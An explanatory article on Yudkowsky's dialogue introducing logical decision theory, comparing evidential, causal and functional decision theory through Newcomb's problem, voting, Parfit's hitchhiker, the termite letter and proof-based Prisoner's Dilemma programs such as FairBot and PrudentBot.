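# Yudkowsky's introduction to logical decision theory for general readers

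## The dialogue, its companions and the three theories they compare

Decision theory is the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would choose. Almost everyone who works on it starts from expected utility. For each option, the agent multiplies a number for how good each possible outcome is by that outcome's probability and adds up the products, then takes the option with the highest total. Theorists disagree about the probability, because it depends on how likely an outcome is if the agent takes a given option, and they have read that "if" in several ways. These readings lead to the same choice in most everyday cases, but they differ when somebody around the agent can predict what it will do or reasons much as it does.

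Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories on which an agent should choose as if it were determining the logical output of its decision algorithm. This algorithm is the reasoning procedure that turns the agent's situation into a choice, considered apart from any one brain or computer that runs it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained the idea to general readers in *An Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Everyone Else* ("the primer"), a dialogue he wrote around 2016 for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles that has since closed.

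### The primer and its versions

In the dialogue, a fictional science journalist, Msr. Querry, interviews a fictional expert, Msr. Anson, for a magazine article on LDT. Querry hopes that the subject is logical decisions. Anson answers that it is decisions about logic, in which a person's choice settles whether a certain theorem is true, though that theorem is far more complicated than the one about Socrates being mortal. Anson starts with voting in a large election, then moves on to a traveller stranded in the desert, the Prisoner's Dilemma, small programs that play that game after reading each other's code, and two people splitting ten dollars. The dialogue includes a few lines of program code but no formulas. The characters in the examples mostly care only about money and survival, which simplifies the problems in the same way that a physics teacher begins by ignoring air resistance.

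Yudkowsky wrote three companions for readers with more background: an *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* and Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*. They overlap heavily and share whole paragraphs, but each starts with material likely to be familiar to its readers. The economists' version starts with bargaining and blackmail, the computer scientists' with a tournament of programs, and the philosophers' with Newcomb's problem. Arbital's *Guide to Logical Decision Theory* used questions about visitors' backgrounds to direct them to the right version. The philosophers' version is still labelled a draft and has notes to self in place of some diagrams.

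The primer's date is approximate. Arbital's index page for the subject, *Logical decision theories*, says that a formal paper from 2017 is "now available" besides the introductions, so the introductions came first. Querry also asks about smart contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain that went live in 2015. The discussion forum LessWrong later took over the Arbital material, according to a note on its copy of the Arbital guide, and lists the primer under a tab marked "Loose Intro". The forum pages show the dates of their latest edits: October 2018 for the economists' companion, August 2019 for the computer scientists' and August 2022 for the philosophers'.

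The surviving copies of the primer end differently. In the Arbital copy, after the farewells, Anson adds that everything so far was "just a side application" and that the important part is harder to understand, and then the text breaks off with "(In progress.)". Another copy, which corrects some of the spelling and is probably later, ends instead with Querry going off to write the article. Anson never explains what the important part was. Early on, Anson puts off some "life-or-death issues" as too weird for a starting point, and the dialogue never returns to them. The reading list in the philosophers' companion includes an article on why LDT matters for advanced machine intelligence, and that is a fair guess at the missing subject.

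Anson names only one rival to LDT, causal decision theory, the conventional view on which one person's vote almost never makes a difference. Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory and functional decision theory appear in the companions but not in the primer. Omitting them keeps the dialogue short, but a newcomer won't learn from it that evidential theory is an older rival of the causal view and recommends some of the same choices as LDT.

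### Newcomb's problem and the three formulas

In the companion for philosophers, an alien called Omega presents a player with two boxes: a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B. Omega put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Omega has already flown away, and its predictions were correct in all of, say, 73 earlier runs. The player may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). In the original version of the problem, Omega also left box B empty for anyone it expected to decide by tossing a coin.

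People who one-box tend to end up rich, which seems like a reason to one-box. But the money is already in box B or it isn't, and either way the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than box B alone. This is the standard example of a Newcomblike problem, a decision problem in which your choice is correlated with something it doesn't physically cause, such as a prediction of that choice.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the choice as a piece of news: choose the act that you would be most pleased to learn you had performed. Its formula is the one that most textbooks print for expected utility in general:

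EU(a) = Σ U(o) · P(o | a)

Here EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, o is a possible outcome, U(o) is the utility of o, and Σ sums over all outcomes. P(o | a) is ordinary conditional probability, the probability the agent would give to o if it learned that it had done a. The companions describe this formula as almost universally agreed to be wrong, which is a little strong, since EDT still has defenders among philosophers. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that the formula is also undefined when the agent is certain it will not do a, because P(o | a) has no defined value when a has probability zero.

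Suppose, to get some numbers, that Omega is right 99% of the time whichever way the player chooses, and let a dollar count as one unit of utility. For an EDT agent, news of one-boxing means a 99% chance of the million:

0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

News of two-boxing means a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,001,000:

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So the EDT agent one-boxes. With these prizes, it would do so whenever Omega is right more than 50.05% of the time, which supports Soares and Fallenstein's remark that Newcomblike problems do not depend on perfect predictors.

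Causal decision theory (CDT) is the current academic standard: choose the act whose physical effects are best, holding fixed everything the act does not cause. The companions bring out the difference from EDT with a pair of sentences that philosophers have long used. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true, given that Kennedy was shot. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a much bolder claim, about how history would have run from an altered point. CDT puts the second kind of "if" into the formula:

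EU(a) = Σ U(o) · P(a □→ o)

The box-arrow marks a counterfactual, so P(a □→ o) is the probability that o would occur if the agent took action a. The other symbols mean the same as before.

Philosophers often take such counterfactuals as given. The companion for computer scientists instead uses a method from Judea Pearl's theory of causal models, with the notation P(o | do(a)). A causal model is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, plus a rule for each item that gives its probability once its immediate causes are known. To compute P(o | do(a)), one cuts every arrow leading into the action, sets the action to a, and recalculates with the other rules unchanged. Only the probabilities of things downstream of the action can change. In one of Pearl's examples, the season influences both the rain and a garden sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement. Seeing the sprinkler on is evidence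 about the season, and hence about rain, but switching it on by hand wets the pavement without affecting the season or the rain.

In Newcomb's problem the contents of box B lie upstream of the player's act, so a CDT agent leaves their probability alone while it compares the options. The philosophers' companion supposes that two-thirds of people one-box, which gives a player who has not yet decided a two-thirds chance that the box is full:

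- one-boxing: 2/3 × $1,000,000 ≈ $666,667
- two-boxing: 2/3 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 ≈ $667,667

The agent takes both boxes. It would do so whatever starting probability it used, because the chance of a full box adds the same amount to the expected payoff of each choice and leaves two-boxing $1,000 ahead. But $667,667 is a poor forecast of what this agent will earn, since two-boxers average $11,000 against a predictor with 99% accuracy. This mismatch is one of Yudkowsky's objections to CDT.

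Functional decision theory (FDT) is the member of the LDT family for which the companions give a formula:

Q(s) = ( argmax over π in Π of Σ U(o) · P(⌜Q = π⌝ ▷ o) ) (s)

Q is the agent's decision algorithm, the whole calculation now running, and s is what the agent currently perceives. A policy, π, is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, and Π is the set of available policies. The corner marks turn "Q = π" into the proposition that the algorithm's output is, as a matter of logic, the policy π. P(⌜Q = π⌝ ▷ o) is the probability of outcome o, given that logical fact. "Argmax" picks the policy with the highest sum, and the (s) at the end applies that policy to what the agent actually perceives to produce an action. So an FDT agent evaluates complete policies before it consults its observations, a feature theorists call updatelessness.

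A simpler relative, timeless decision theory, is enough for Newcomb's problem. The philosophers' companion adds the output of Q to the causal diagram, with one arrow to Omega's prediction, made at seven in the morning, and another to the player's decision at eight. A CDT agent intervenes on the eight o'clock decision, while a timeless agent intervenes on Q but otherwise follows the same rules of cutting and recalculating. Setting Q to "one-box" therefore changes both the prediction and the act. If Omega's 1% of errors are random slips in reading Q, the totals are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes.

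Those are EDT's figures, but the agent has reached them by CDT's method. Some advocates therefore describe LDT as causal decision theory with a few logical facts added to the diagram. The difference in method matters when a choice is correlated with something that does not depend on the algorithm's output, such as a disease that inclines people towards one of the options. Unlike an FDT agent, an EDT agent takes that correlation into account when choosing.

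The weak point is the symbol ▷, which nobody has a general method for computing. The companion for computer scientists describes FDT as the most general form of LDT but also as formally incomplete. Two special cases do work. Timeless theory handles problems for which somebody has already drawn the logical facts into the diagram. Proof-based theory adds "Q = π" as a premise to a formal proof system and uses what follows, with odd results in some edge cases. In the version for philosophers, Yudkowsky replies that CDT is no better off when its users treat counterfactuals as self-evident. This is a fair reply to those users, but it has less force against CDT in Pearl's form, which has a definite rule once the diagram is drawn. Drawing the diagram is a difficulty for both sides. Soares and Fallenstein observe that it is not obvious how to draw one in which the act of an agent made of transistors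 or neurons appears as a single item.

### Two calculators

The primer has to explain this without symbols, so Anson uses arithmetic. If a pocket calculator on Earth and another on Mars are both asked for 2 + 2, both will show 4, although no signal could pass between the planets in time. Neither causes the other's answer. They agree because they compute the same thing. Anson wants Querry to see a decision the same way, as the answer to a calculation that other people are running too. On this view, a CDT agent reasons as if a calculator on Mars could show 5 while every other calculator still showed 4.

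Wei Dai had expressed much the same idea in programming terms in a 2009 LessWrong post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. If a decision algorithm returns one answer instead of another, every program that calls it with the same input receives that answer, and any logically equivalent algorithm must return it too. Dai treats the physical world as one more program that calls the algorithm, so choosing well means picking the output that leads to the best run of that program.

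Asking what would happen if a calculator showed 5 is peculiar because it can't show 5. Similarly, an algorithm can have only one output, so all but one of the alternatives an LDT agent considers are logically impossible, though the agent does not yet know which. A logical counterfactual is an answer to what would be the case if an algorithm had an output that it does not have, and ▷ is meant to supply such answers. The philosophers' companion suggests, as a rule of thumb, that anyone who has to imagine that 91 (7 × 13) is prime should at least imagine it prime everywhere, not prime on some occasions and composite on others.

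The calculators Anson uses to explain voters are an easy case, however, because they carry out exactly the same computation, whereas two voters share at most a way of thinking. Yudkowsky concedes to his philosophical readers that timeless theory may be unable to represent anything more complicated than one exact algorithm running in two places, so the formal theory may not cover voters.

### Where the idea came from

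Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* dates Robert Nozick's discussion of Newcomb's problem to 1969 and Douglas Hofstadter's idea of superrationality to 1985. Hofstadter suggested that a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma should take into account that the other player is reasoning in a very similar situation and will probably reach the same answer. LessWrong users were discussing Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory before he published it as a paper in 2010. Dai opened a post in August 2009 by remarking that there seemed little hope of seeing it soon. Dai's own proposal became known as updateless decision theory, and in February 2010 he revised it to search over policies instead of single actions, which is where the π in the FDT formula comes from. Soares and Fallenstein identified policy selection and logical counterfactuals as the two insights worth building on. In October 2017 Yudkowsky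 and Nate Soares published the paper on functional decision theory, which Arbital's index page recommends to readers who prefer a paper to a dialogue.

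## Voting, the stranded hitchhiker and the cases against evidential theory

Anson's first example is an election that Kodos wins with 500,833 votes to Kang's 500,220. If any one Kodos voter had stayed at home, Kodos would still have won with 500,832 votes, so it seems that nobody's vote made a difference. Querry asks where the result came from in that case.

Anson answers by considering the large group of people who weigh up whether to vote in much the same way. They will probably all decide the same thing, so each should ask whether the benefits of all of them voting outweigh the drawbacks. Kodos won by 613 votes, so no single vote decided the election, but if 614 Kodos voters had stayed at home together, Kang would have won by one.

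To make the contrast clearer for economists, Yudkowsky supposes that the right result is worth a billion dollars. If a million people vote and the margin is one vote, half a million CDT agents on the winning side each conclude that their own vote produced the whole billion. If the margin is three votes, each concludes that their vote produced nothing. On the LDT view, 50,000 like-minded voters who swung the election can say that they produced the billion together, and that it took 50,000 trips to the polls.

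The "everyone like you" test does not require altruism, so a selfish voter can use it too. Suppose that a cohort has n members, that each member loses c by voting and gains b if their candidate wins, and that the cohort's turnout raises the chance of winning by p. The cohort gains overall if n·p·b > n·c. Dividing by n gives p·b > c, which is also the condition for a selfish member to gain by voting, provided that the member treats the cohort's decision as their own.

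The two sums differ when people outside the cohort also benefit. If the billion dollars is spread evenly over a million citizens, each gains $1,000. If voting costs $20, a cohort of 50,000 pays $1 million in total. Members who count every citizen's gain should vote if the cohort's turnout raises the chance of winning by more than 0.1 percentage points. Selfish members would vote only if it raised the chance by more than 2 points, since $20 is 2% of $1,000. The sums can also differ when costs or benefits are unequal within the cohort. Anson does not say whose benefits count.

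### What the other theories recommend

Anson first says that one vote has only a tiny chance of making a difference, but later says that it never does. This change hides the usual economic case for voting, which multiplies that chance by what is at stake.

Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2012), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated the chance that one vote decides an American presidential election. They multiplied the chance that a state's electoral votes are necessary for victory by the chance that the state is tied if they are. A week before the 2008 election, the result was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. The national average was 1 in 60 million, according to Gelman (2008) in a post with the same title. For 2016, Gelman (2016) reported 1 in a million in New Hampshire and Colorado, and around 1 in a billion or less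 in the safest states. Neyman (2024), in *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, estimated 1 in 3 million for Pennsylvania and raised this to about 1 in a million a week before polling day.

Suppose the better candidate would make each of 300 million people $100 better off, or $30 billion in all. With a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, a vote is worth $3,000 to the country on average, and a thousandth of a cent to the person who casts it. So a CDT agent that cares even a little about its fellow citizens has good reason to vote. Gelman thinks most voters do have the good of the country in mind. Some readers objected that courts and recounts would settle any election that close. Gelman replied that a single vote can also trigger the recount.

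The example therefore distinguishes LDT from CDT mainly for selfish voters and people in safe states. It does not distinguish LDT from EDT, because an EDT agent in a like-minded cohort also votes, since its vote is evidence that more of the others voted.

### How many people think like you

Douglas Hofstadter tested something close to the cohort idea in 1983, as he describes in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). He wrote to twenty friends and invited them to play a Prisoner's Dilemma for prize money from *Scientific American*. In this game, each player does better by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Each friend was to send in either C for cooperate or D for defect, which would count as a move against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator would get $5 while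 the cooperator got nothing. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected, but a player would earn at least $19 more by sending D, whatever the other nineteen did.

Hofstadter hoped the players would cooperate, as superrationality recommends. If all the players reason their way to the same answer, they will either all cooperate or all defect, and cooperating pays everyone more. Fourteen friends defected and got $43 each, while six cooperated and got $15 each. Even some of the six had not followed Hofstadter's reasoning. One tossed a coin, and another did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

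The economists' companion reverses the final count, giving 14 cooperators and 6 defectors. This must be a slip, because the same passage reports five defections among the first seven replies and treats the final count as what one would extrapolate from them.

Yudkowsky infers from the extrapolation that each early respondent could think of about two of the remaining thirteen as making the same choice they did, and concedes that this is too few for cooperating to earn more than defecting. If k other players are certain to do whatever you do, and c of the rest cooperate, then cooperating earns you 3(k + c) dollars and defecting earns you 4c + 19. Cooperating is better when 3k > c + 19. This requires k to be at least seven even if everybody else defects, and at least eight if the rest split roughly as Hofstadter's friends did.

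The inference itself is doubtful. Seven draws from an urn are a fair guide to the next thirteen, even though the balls have no special link to one another. Similarly, early replies can predict later ones if all the players come from the same population, whether or not any two reason alike.

In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (Bensinger 2021), Nick Beckstead of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy asked researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) how one would estimate, even in principle, how many extra votes a candidate gets when one person decides to vote. The standard answer is one. Abram Demski of MIRI said that the number depends on how strongly people's decisions correlate, which he called the EDT answer. But he added that the people whom decision theory would persuade to vote are a very small group, so each of them should mostly act as if casting a single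 vote. He suspected that this might be an underestimate, but did not explain why.

Demski's point seriously weakens the primer's example. As long as a cohort is small compared with the uncertainty about the margin, its chance of deciding the election grows roughly in proportion to its size. If one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance, a thousand votes have about a 1 in 10,000 chance, and a selfish voter with a $20 cost would have to gain $200,000 from victory to justify voting. With 50,000 votes, the figure falls to $4,000. The example weakens further if the shared reasoning is about whether to vote at all, because Kang's supporters can follow it too. If 10,000 people reason alike and 5,200 of them favour Kodos, their joint turnout gives Kodos a net gain of only 400 votes.

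### Parfit's hitchhiker

Querry wonders whether this is just Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that logical people should act as they would want all logical people to act. Anson replies with Parfit's Hitchhiker, a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying of thirst in the desert when a driver pulls up and asks whether you will pay $1,000 once you reach the city. The driver is selfish and very good at reading faces. You are also selfish, and bad at hiding what you think. Nobody will enforce the promise, because suing you would take more than $1,000 worth of the driver's time.

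The driver's decision depends on what you would do once you reached the city. A CDT agent in the city would reason that refusing to pay cannot put it back in the desert, so it would keep the money. In the desert it already knows this, its face shows it, and the driver leaves without it. The primer does not discuss EDT here, but Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* explains that an EDT agent in the city could already see that it had survived, so paying would bring no further good news. It would also refuse, and so it dies in the desert for the same reason.

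An LDT agent pays the driver. The algorithm that decides whether to pay runs twice, once in the desert when the agent predicts its own choice and once in the city, and both runs must give the same answer. If that answer were "refuse", the driver would have left the agent behind. The agent therefore compares losing $1,000 with losing its life, even though it is already safe in the city.

Anson uses the case to separate LDT from the Golden Rule and from Kant. In the election, many people ran the same algorithm, so the rule "do what you would want everyone like you to do" led to much the same choice as LDT. Here both runs of the algorithm take place in one person's head. The traveller is not treating the driver as the traveller would like to be treated, and the two have quite different reasons for acting. The nearest thing to a moral rule is to act later as you would want your earlier self to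 predict.

The driver need not be a perfect judge of faces. Arbital points out that a fairly good one is enough if the change in your chance of survival is worth more to you than $1,000. Suppose that you value your life at $1,000,000 and that drivers rescue 90% of the people who would pay. Being a payer is then worth

0.90 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $899,100

Being a non-payer is worth $1,000,000 times the chance that a driver rescues non-payers. Being a payer is worth more if that chance is below 89.91%, which is only 0.09 percentage points lower than the chance for payers. A CDT agent can accept this arithmetic and would be glad to be a payer, but it denies that the arithmetic gives it a reason to pay once it has been rescued.

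### Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent

If a life is worth $1,000,000, the hitchhiker's problem has nearly the same structure as a variant of Newcomb's problem that the companions credit to Gary Drescher. Both boxes are transparent, and Omega has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicted that the player would take only box B on seeing it full. The rule has to specify "on seeing it full" because some players might take both boxes when box B is full and only box B when it is empty, and Omega could not apply a rule that simply rewarded one-boxing to them. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* also makes Omega slightly fallible, so that a player who sees the million and thinks about taking both boxes is not considering something already known to be impossible.

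CDT again recommends taking both boxes, and this time EDT does too. In the original problem, one-boxing was good news about a box the player could not see into, but here the player can see the money. If an EDT agent imagines learning that it took both boxes, it still believes the box is full and concludes that Omega made a mistake. Since Omega can foresee this, EDT agents almost never see a full box. Yudkowsky remarks that such an agent might even beg you not to make box B transparent, because seeing inside would cost it the million.

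LDT recommends taking only box B and leaving a visible $1,000 behind. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, lists this among the theory's "insane recommendations". It is harder to accept than paying the driver, although the two cases have almost the same structure. Part of the reason may be that the driver has an ordinary motive and Omega's is unknown.

### Binding oneself beforehand

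A causal theorist can say that the traveller's mistake was to reach the city still free not to pay. A CDT agent in the desert has good reason to commit itself to paying, say by arranging a penalty of more than $1,000 for breaking its word. If it can do that, it gets home as safely as an LDT agent. It could also learn to control its facial expression, which is a physical cause of what the driver believes.

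The philosophers' companion answers that the traveller may not have that kind of control, in which case the link between the later choice and the present expression is a fact of the situation. Yudkowsky adds that if travellers could control their faces, and drivers knew it, drivers would stop treating faces as evidence. The traveller may also have no way to arrange a penalty in the desert. An LDT agent does not need one to control its own later choice, because it never wants its later self to choose differently. Yudkowsky grants that public commitments would still be useful to it in practice, since other people may not know what algorithm it is running.

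Yudkowsky thinks central banks face a similar difficulty. They want investors to believe they will not rescue reckless institutions. But when one of those institutions is about to collapse, a rescue looks far more convenient, and the benefits of the earlier belief are in the past. Investors can foresee this and act as if a rescue will come.

### Toxoplasmosis and the tickle defence

The hitchhiker case counts against both CDT and EDT. The companions also include two cases aimed only at EDT, on which CDT and LDT agree.

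Toxoplasmosis is an infection that cats can pass on, and researchers once thought that it made people fonder of cats, though Yudkowsky notes that the finding may not have replicated. In his example, a vet has certified that the cat in front of you is free of it, but if you stroke the cat, an observer will conclude that you are 10% more likely to be infected already. If that means ten percentage points, and an infection is as bad as losing $5,000, then an EDT agent treats stroking the cat as $500 worth of bad news. This is far more than the pleasure is worth, so the agent doesn't stroke the cat.

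Most decision theorists find this absurd, since leaving the cat alone does not cure the infection. A CDT agent strokes the cat because any infection came before the choice. An LDT agent also strokes it, because the infection does not depend on the output of its algorithm. If everyone who reasoned as it does left cats alone, stroking would no longer be a sign of infection, but just as many people would be infected. Philosophers more often discuss a problem with the same structure, the smoking lesion, in which a gene causes both lung cancer and the urge to smoke.

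Defenders of EDT reply that the parasite has to influence the choice somehow, presumably through a feeling. An agent that notices this feeling, the "tickle", already has evidence of infection before it decides. Suppose that 30% of people who feel a strong urge to stroke cats are infected, and that the parasite affects behaviour only through the urge. Then 30% of those who feel the urge are infected, whether or not they give in to it. Once the agent knows about the urge, its act provides no further evidence of infection, so EDT recommends stroking the cat. Demski accepts a similar conclusion in Bensinger's record, where he says that EDT and CDT do the same thing in the smoking lesion.

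The defence works only if the agent can observe whatever is influencing its decision. A parasite that changed the decision without producing any noticeable feeling would bring the problem back. But that objection is weak coming from the philosophers' companion, because FDT assumes that an agent knows its own algorithm. The companion admits that if infected agents have slightly different preferences, each agent should already have observed its own preferences and updated its beliefs about the infection. An EDT agent with the same self-knowledge would have done so too.

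Recovering a similar case requires a hypothetical mixed group of EDT and LDT agents. In the companion's version, Omega tells them that, by pure chance, 20% of those who will stroke the cat after hearing this are infected, compared with 10% of those who won't. The companion lists a more realistic LDT, for agents with incomplete knowledge of their own algorithms, as an open problem.

Self-knowledge can also hurt an EDT agent. Demski argues that in the original Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent will learn to take both boxes if Omega predicts its choice no better than the agent itself can, because the agent's own forecast already includes everything its choice could reveal about box B. The agent keeps one-boxing only if Omega knows something about the agent's choice that the agent doesn't.

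### The termites letter

The second case is a harder problem for EDT. You own a large apartment complex, and termite damage would cost you $1,000,000. Someone with a strong reputation for honesty and for predicting people writes to ask you for $1,000, assuring you that exactly one of two things is true: your building has termites, or the sender predicted that you would pay. In Yudkowsky's *Termite dilemma*, the sender adds that they did not cause the termites, if there are any. The case is also known as XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "one or the other but not both", though Yudkowsky objects that it isn't blackmail in the usual sense.

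An EDT agent believes the letter and treats its own choice as evidence about the termites. If it pays, the sender almost certainly predicted that, so there are no termites and it loses $1,000. If it refuses, the sender almost certainly predicted that instead, so there are termites and it loses $1,000,000. The agent therefore pays. A CDT agent refuses because paying has no effect on whether there are termites.

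An LDT agent compares policies. Suppose that the sender predicts perfectly and writes whenever the letter would be true:

| Owner's policy | Building has termites | Building has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| Refuse | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

An owner's policy on paying affects which buildings get letters but not which have termites. With a 1% chance of termites, an owner who would pay loses $10,990 on average, and one who would refuse loses $10,000.

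The philosophers' companion says that nobody would send an LDT agent the letter because there is no money in it, but this explanation is incomplete. If the sender wrote only to people who were expected to pay, the letter's arrival would prove that the building had no termites, and an EDT agent who knew this could refuse without worrying. The trap works only if the sender also writes, for no profit, to people who will refuse and whose buildings have termites.

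An evidential agent also avoids this mistake if it chooses its policy before the letter arrives. At that point, learning that it is the kind of owner who refuses would give it no evidence about termites, so it does the calculation in the table and refuses. By similar reasoning, it would settle in advance on paying the driver in the desert. Ordinary EDT goes wrong in both cases because it considers its evidence before choosing. Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, asked in Bensinger's exchange for a case in which FDT and an updateless version of EDT would disagree. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI thought that evidential and causal versions of an updateless theory differ only for agents with "weird non-Bayesian epistemics" (beliefs that do not follow the standard rules of probability), but added that, unfortunately, this includes all agents.

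## Programs that read each other's code, and how to split ten dollars

After the hitchhiker example, Querry asks whether LDT lets anyone do something new, apart from changing which choices people call reasonable. Anson answers that people can use it to build programs that cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma when each program knows the other's code.

In the primer's version of the game, two players privately press a button marked C (cooperate) or D (defect). Both get $2 if both press C, and $1 if both press D. If they press different buttons, the defector gets $3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Pressing D pays $1 more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by switching alone.

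Anson's everyday example is a journal that charges universities $20,000 a year. The journal is prestigious because researchers send it their best papers, and they do that because it is prestigious. This problem is easier than the Prisoner's Dilemma. If all the researchers moved to a free journal, none would have a reason to move back, whereas two cooperating players can each gain by defecting.

A CDT agent defects even against its own clone. According to Anson, LDT agents cooperate if each knows that the other is an LDT agent, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Real players know much less about each other. Suppose the other player has a probability r of reasoning as you do, and so making the same choice, and otherwise moves independently of you. Cooperating gains you $1 in the first case and loses you $1 in the second, so it is worthwhile only if r is above one half. In the companion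 for economists, Yudkowsky also considers a game that pays each player $100 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $101 and the cooperator gets nothing. Cooperating now gains you $99 or loses you $1, so r only has to exceed 1%.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Anson's first program, FairBot1, runs its opponent's code to see how the opponent would play against FairBot1, and makes the same move. An opponent gets $2 for cooperating with it and $1 for defecting. But if FairBot1 meets a copy of itself, each runs the other, which runs the first again, so neither ever produces an answer.

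FairBot2 instead cooperates if it can prove, in ordinary arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Anson says, without explaining further, that two FairBot2s cooperate with each other thanks to Löb's theorem, "which is magic". Each proves that the other will cooperate, though it might seem that they could also both defect because neither finds a proof.

The theorem concerns Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Proofs can be coded as numbers, so PA can express the sentence "φ has a proof in PA", which logicians write as □φ. Löb showed in 1955 that:

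If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

PA proves □φ → φ only for sentences φ that it can prove anyway, even though the formula means only that φ is true if PA proves it.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, apply this to two FairBots. Yudkowsky was one of the six authors, and they credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. Let A be "the first program cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". PA can prove each of these steps:

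1. □A → B and □B → A, because each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other will.
2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
3. □(A and B) → (A and B), from the first two steps.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B". The proof exists, so both programs find it and cooperate.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let ψ be a sentence equivalent to "□ψ → φ". If ψ has a proof, then so does □ψ → φ. PA can also verify the proof of ψ, so □ψ has a proof too, and therefore φ does. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ. If it also proves □φ → φ, then it proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. So ψ has a proof, and therefore φ does too.

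The result depends on what the programs do when they find no proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also considers CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more trusting than FairBot2. The argument is the same, with cooperation and defection exchanged.

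FairBot2 never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as everything PA proves about the programs is true. Two FairBots need not be identical to cooperate. They can be written in different programming languages or, within limits, use different proof systems.

### PrudentBot

FairBot2's weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. Anson compares CooperateBot to a rock with "cooperate" written on it, and says all decision theorists would defect against a rock. PrudentBot fixes this by cooperating only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, which always defects.

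PrudentBot needs a stronger system for the second proof. FairBot2 defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To be sure of that, one has to know that PA doesn't prove falsehoods of this kind, and PA cannot establish its own consistency. Barasz and colleagues therefore use PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. With the primer's payoffs, their results are:

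| Opponent | PrudentBot's move | Opponent's move | PrudentBot gets | FairBot2 would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot2 | C | C | $2 | $2 |
| PrudentBot | C | C | $2 | $2 |
| CooperateBot | D | C | $3 | $2 |
| DefectBot | D | D | $1 | $1 |

This doesn't make PrudentBot the best possible program. The paper also describes TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot doesn't cooperate with DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against it. If any two programs of this general type ever behave differently, some third program of the type will cooperate with one and defect against the other. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, and answer "no, not yet", because the results assume a perfectly reliable exchange of code and may require enormous computations.

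### What was new about it

Anson exaggerates in saying that this technology did not exist "in any way shape or form" when everyone thought that rational agents had to defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, trace games between submitted programs back to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. Both described a program, now known as CliqueBot, that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea in a 2004 paper, which Arbital's companion for computer scientists misdates to 2010. Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as one in which no player can do better by submitting a different program. Two CliqueBots form such an equilibrium, in which both cooperate.

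But their cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), a paper by Andrew Critch, points out that adding a single comment to one copy's code would make the other defect. The new achievement was getting programs to cooperate based on what the other program does rather than how its code is written.

Program equilibrium also belongs to conventional game theory. A CDT programmer who enters such a tournament has good reason to submit FairBot2, because the submitted code physically affects what the opponent reads. The programs therefore prove that selfish players can cooperate, but they don't show that CDT is wrong. To show that, Anson needs an agent that is already playing and has to decide what to do.

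### Would a causal agent defect against FairBot1?

Anson's example of such an agent is one facing FairBot1. FairBot1 may have run a minute ago, so it seems that a CDT agent's choice cannot affect it and that the agent should defect.

But FairBot1 chooses by running a copy of its opponent. An agent that knows this may be unable to tell whether it is the real player or the copy. If it is the copy, cooperating causes FairBot1 to cooperate, which is worth $2 to the real player whichever button that player presses. If it is the real player, cooperating costs $1. If the probability of being the copy is s, a CDT agent should cooperate when 2s > 1 − s, that is, when s is more than one third.

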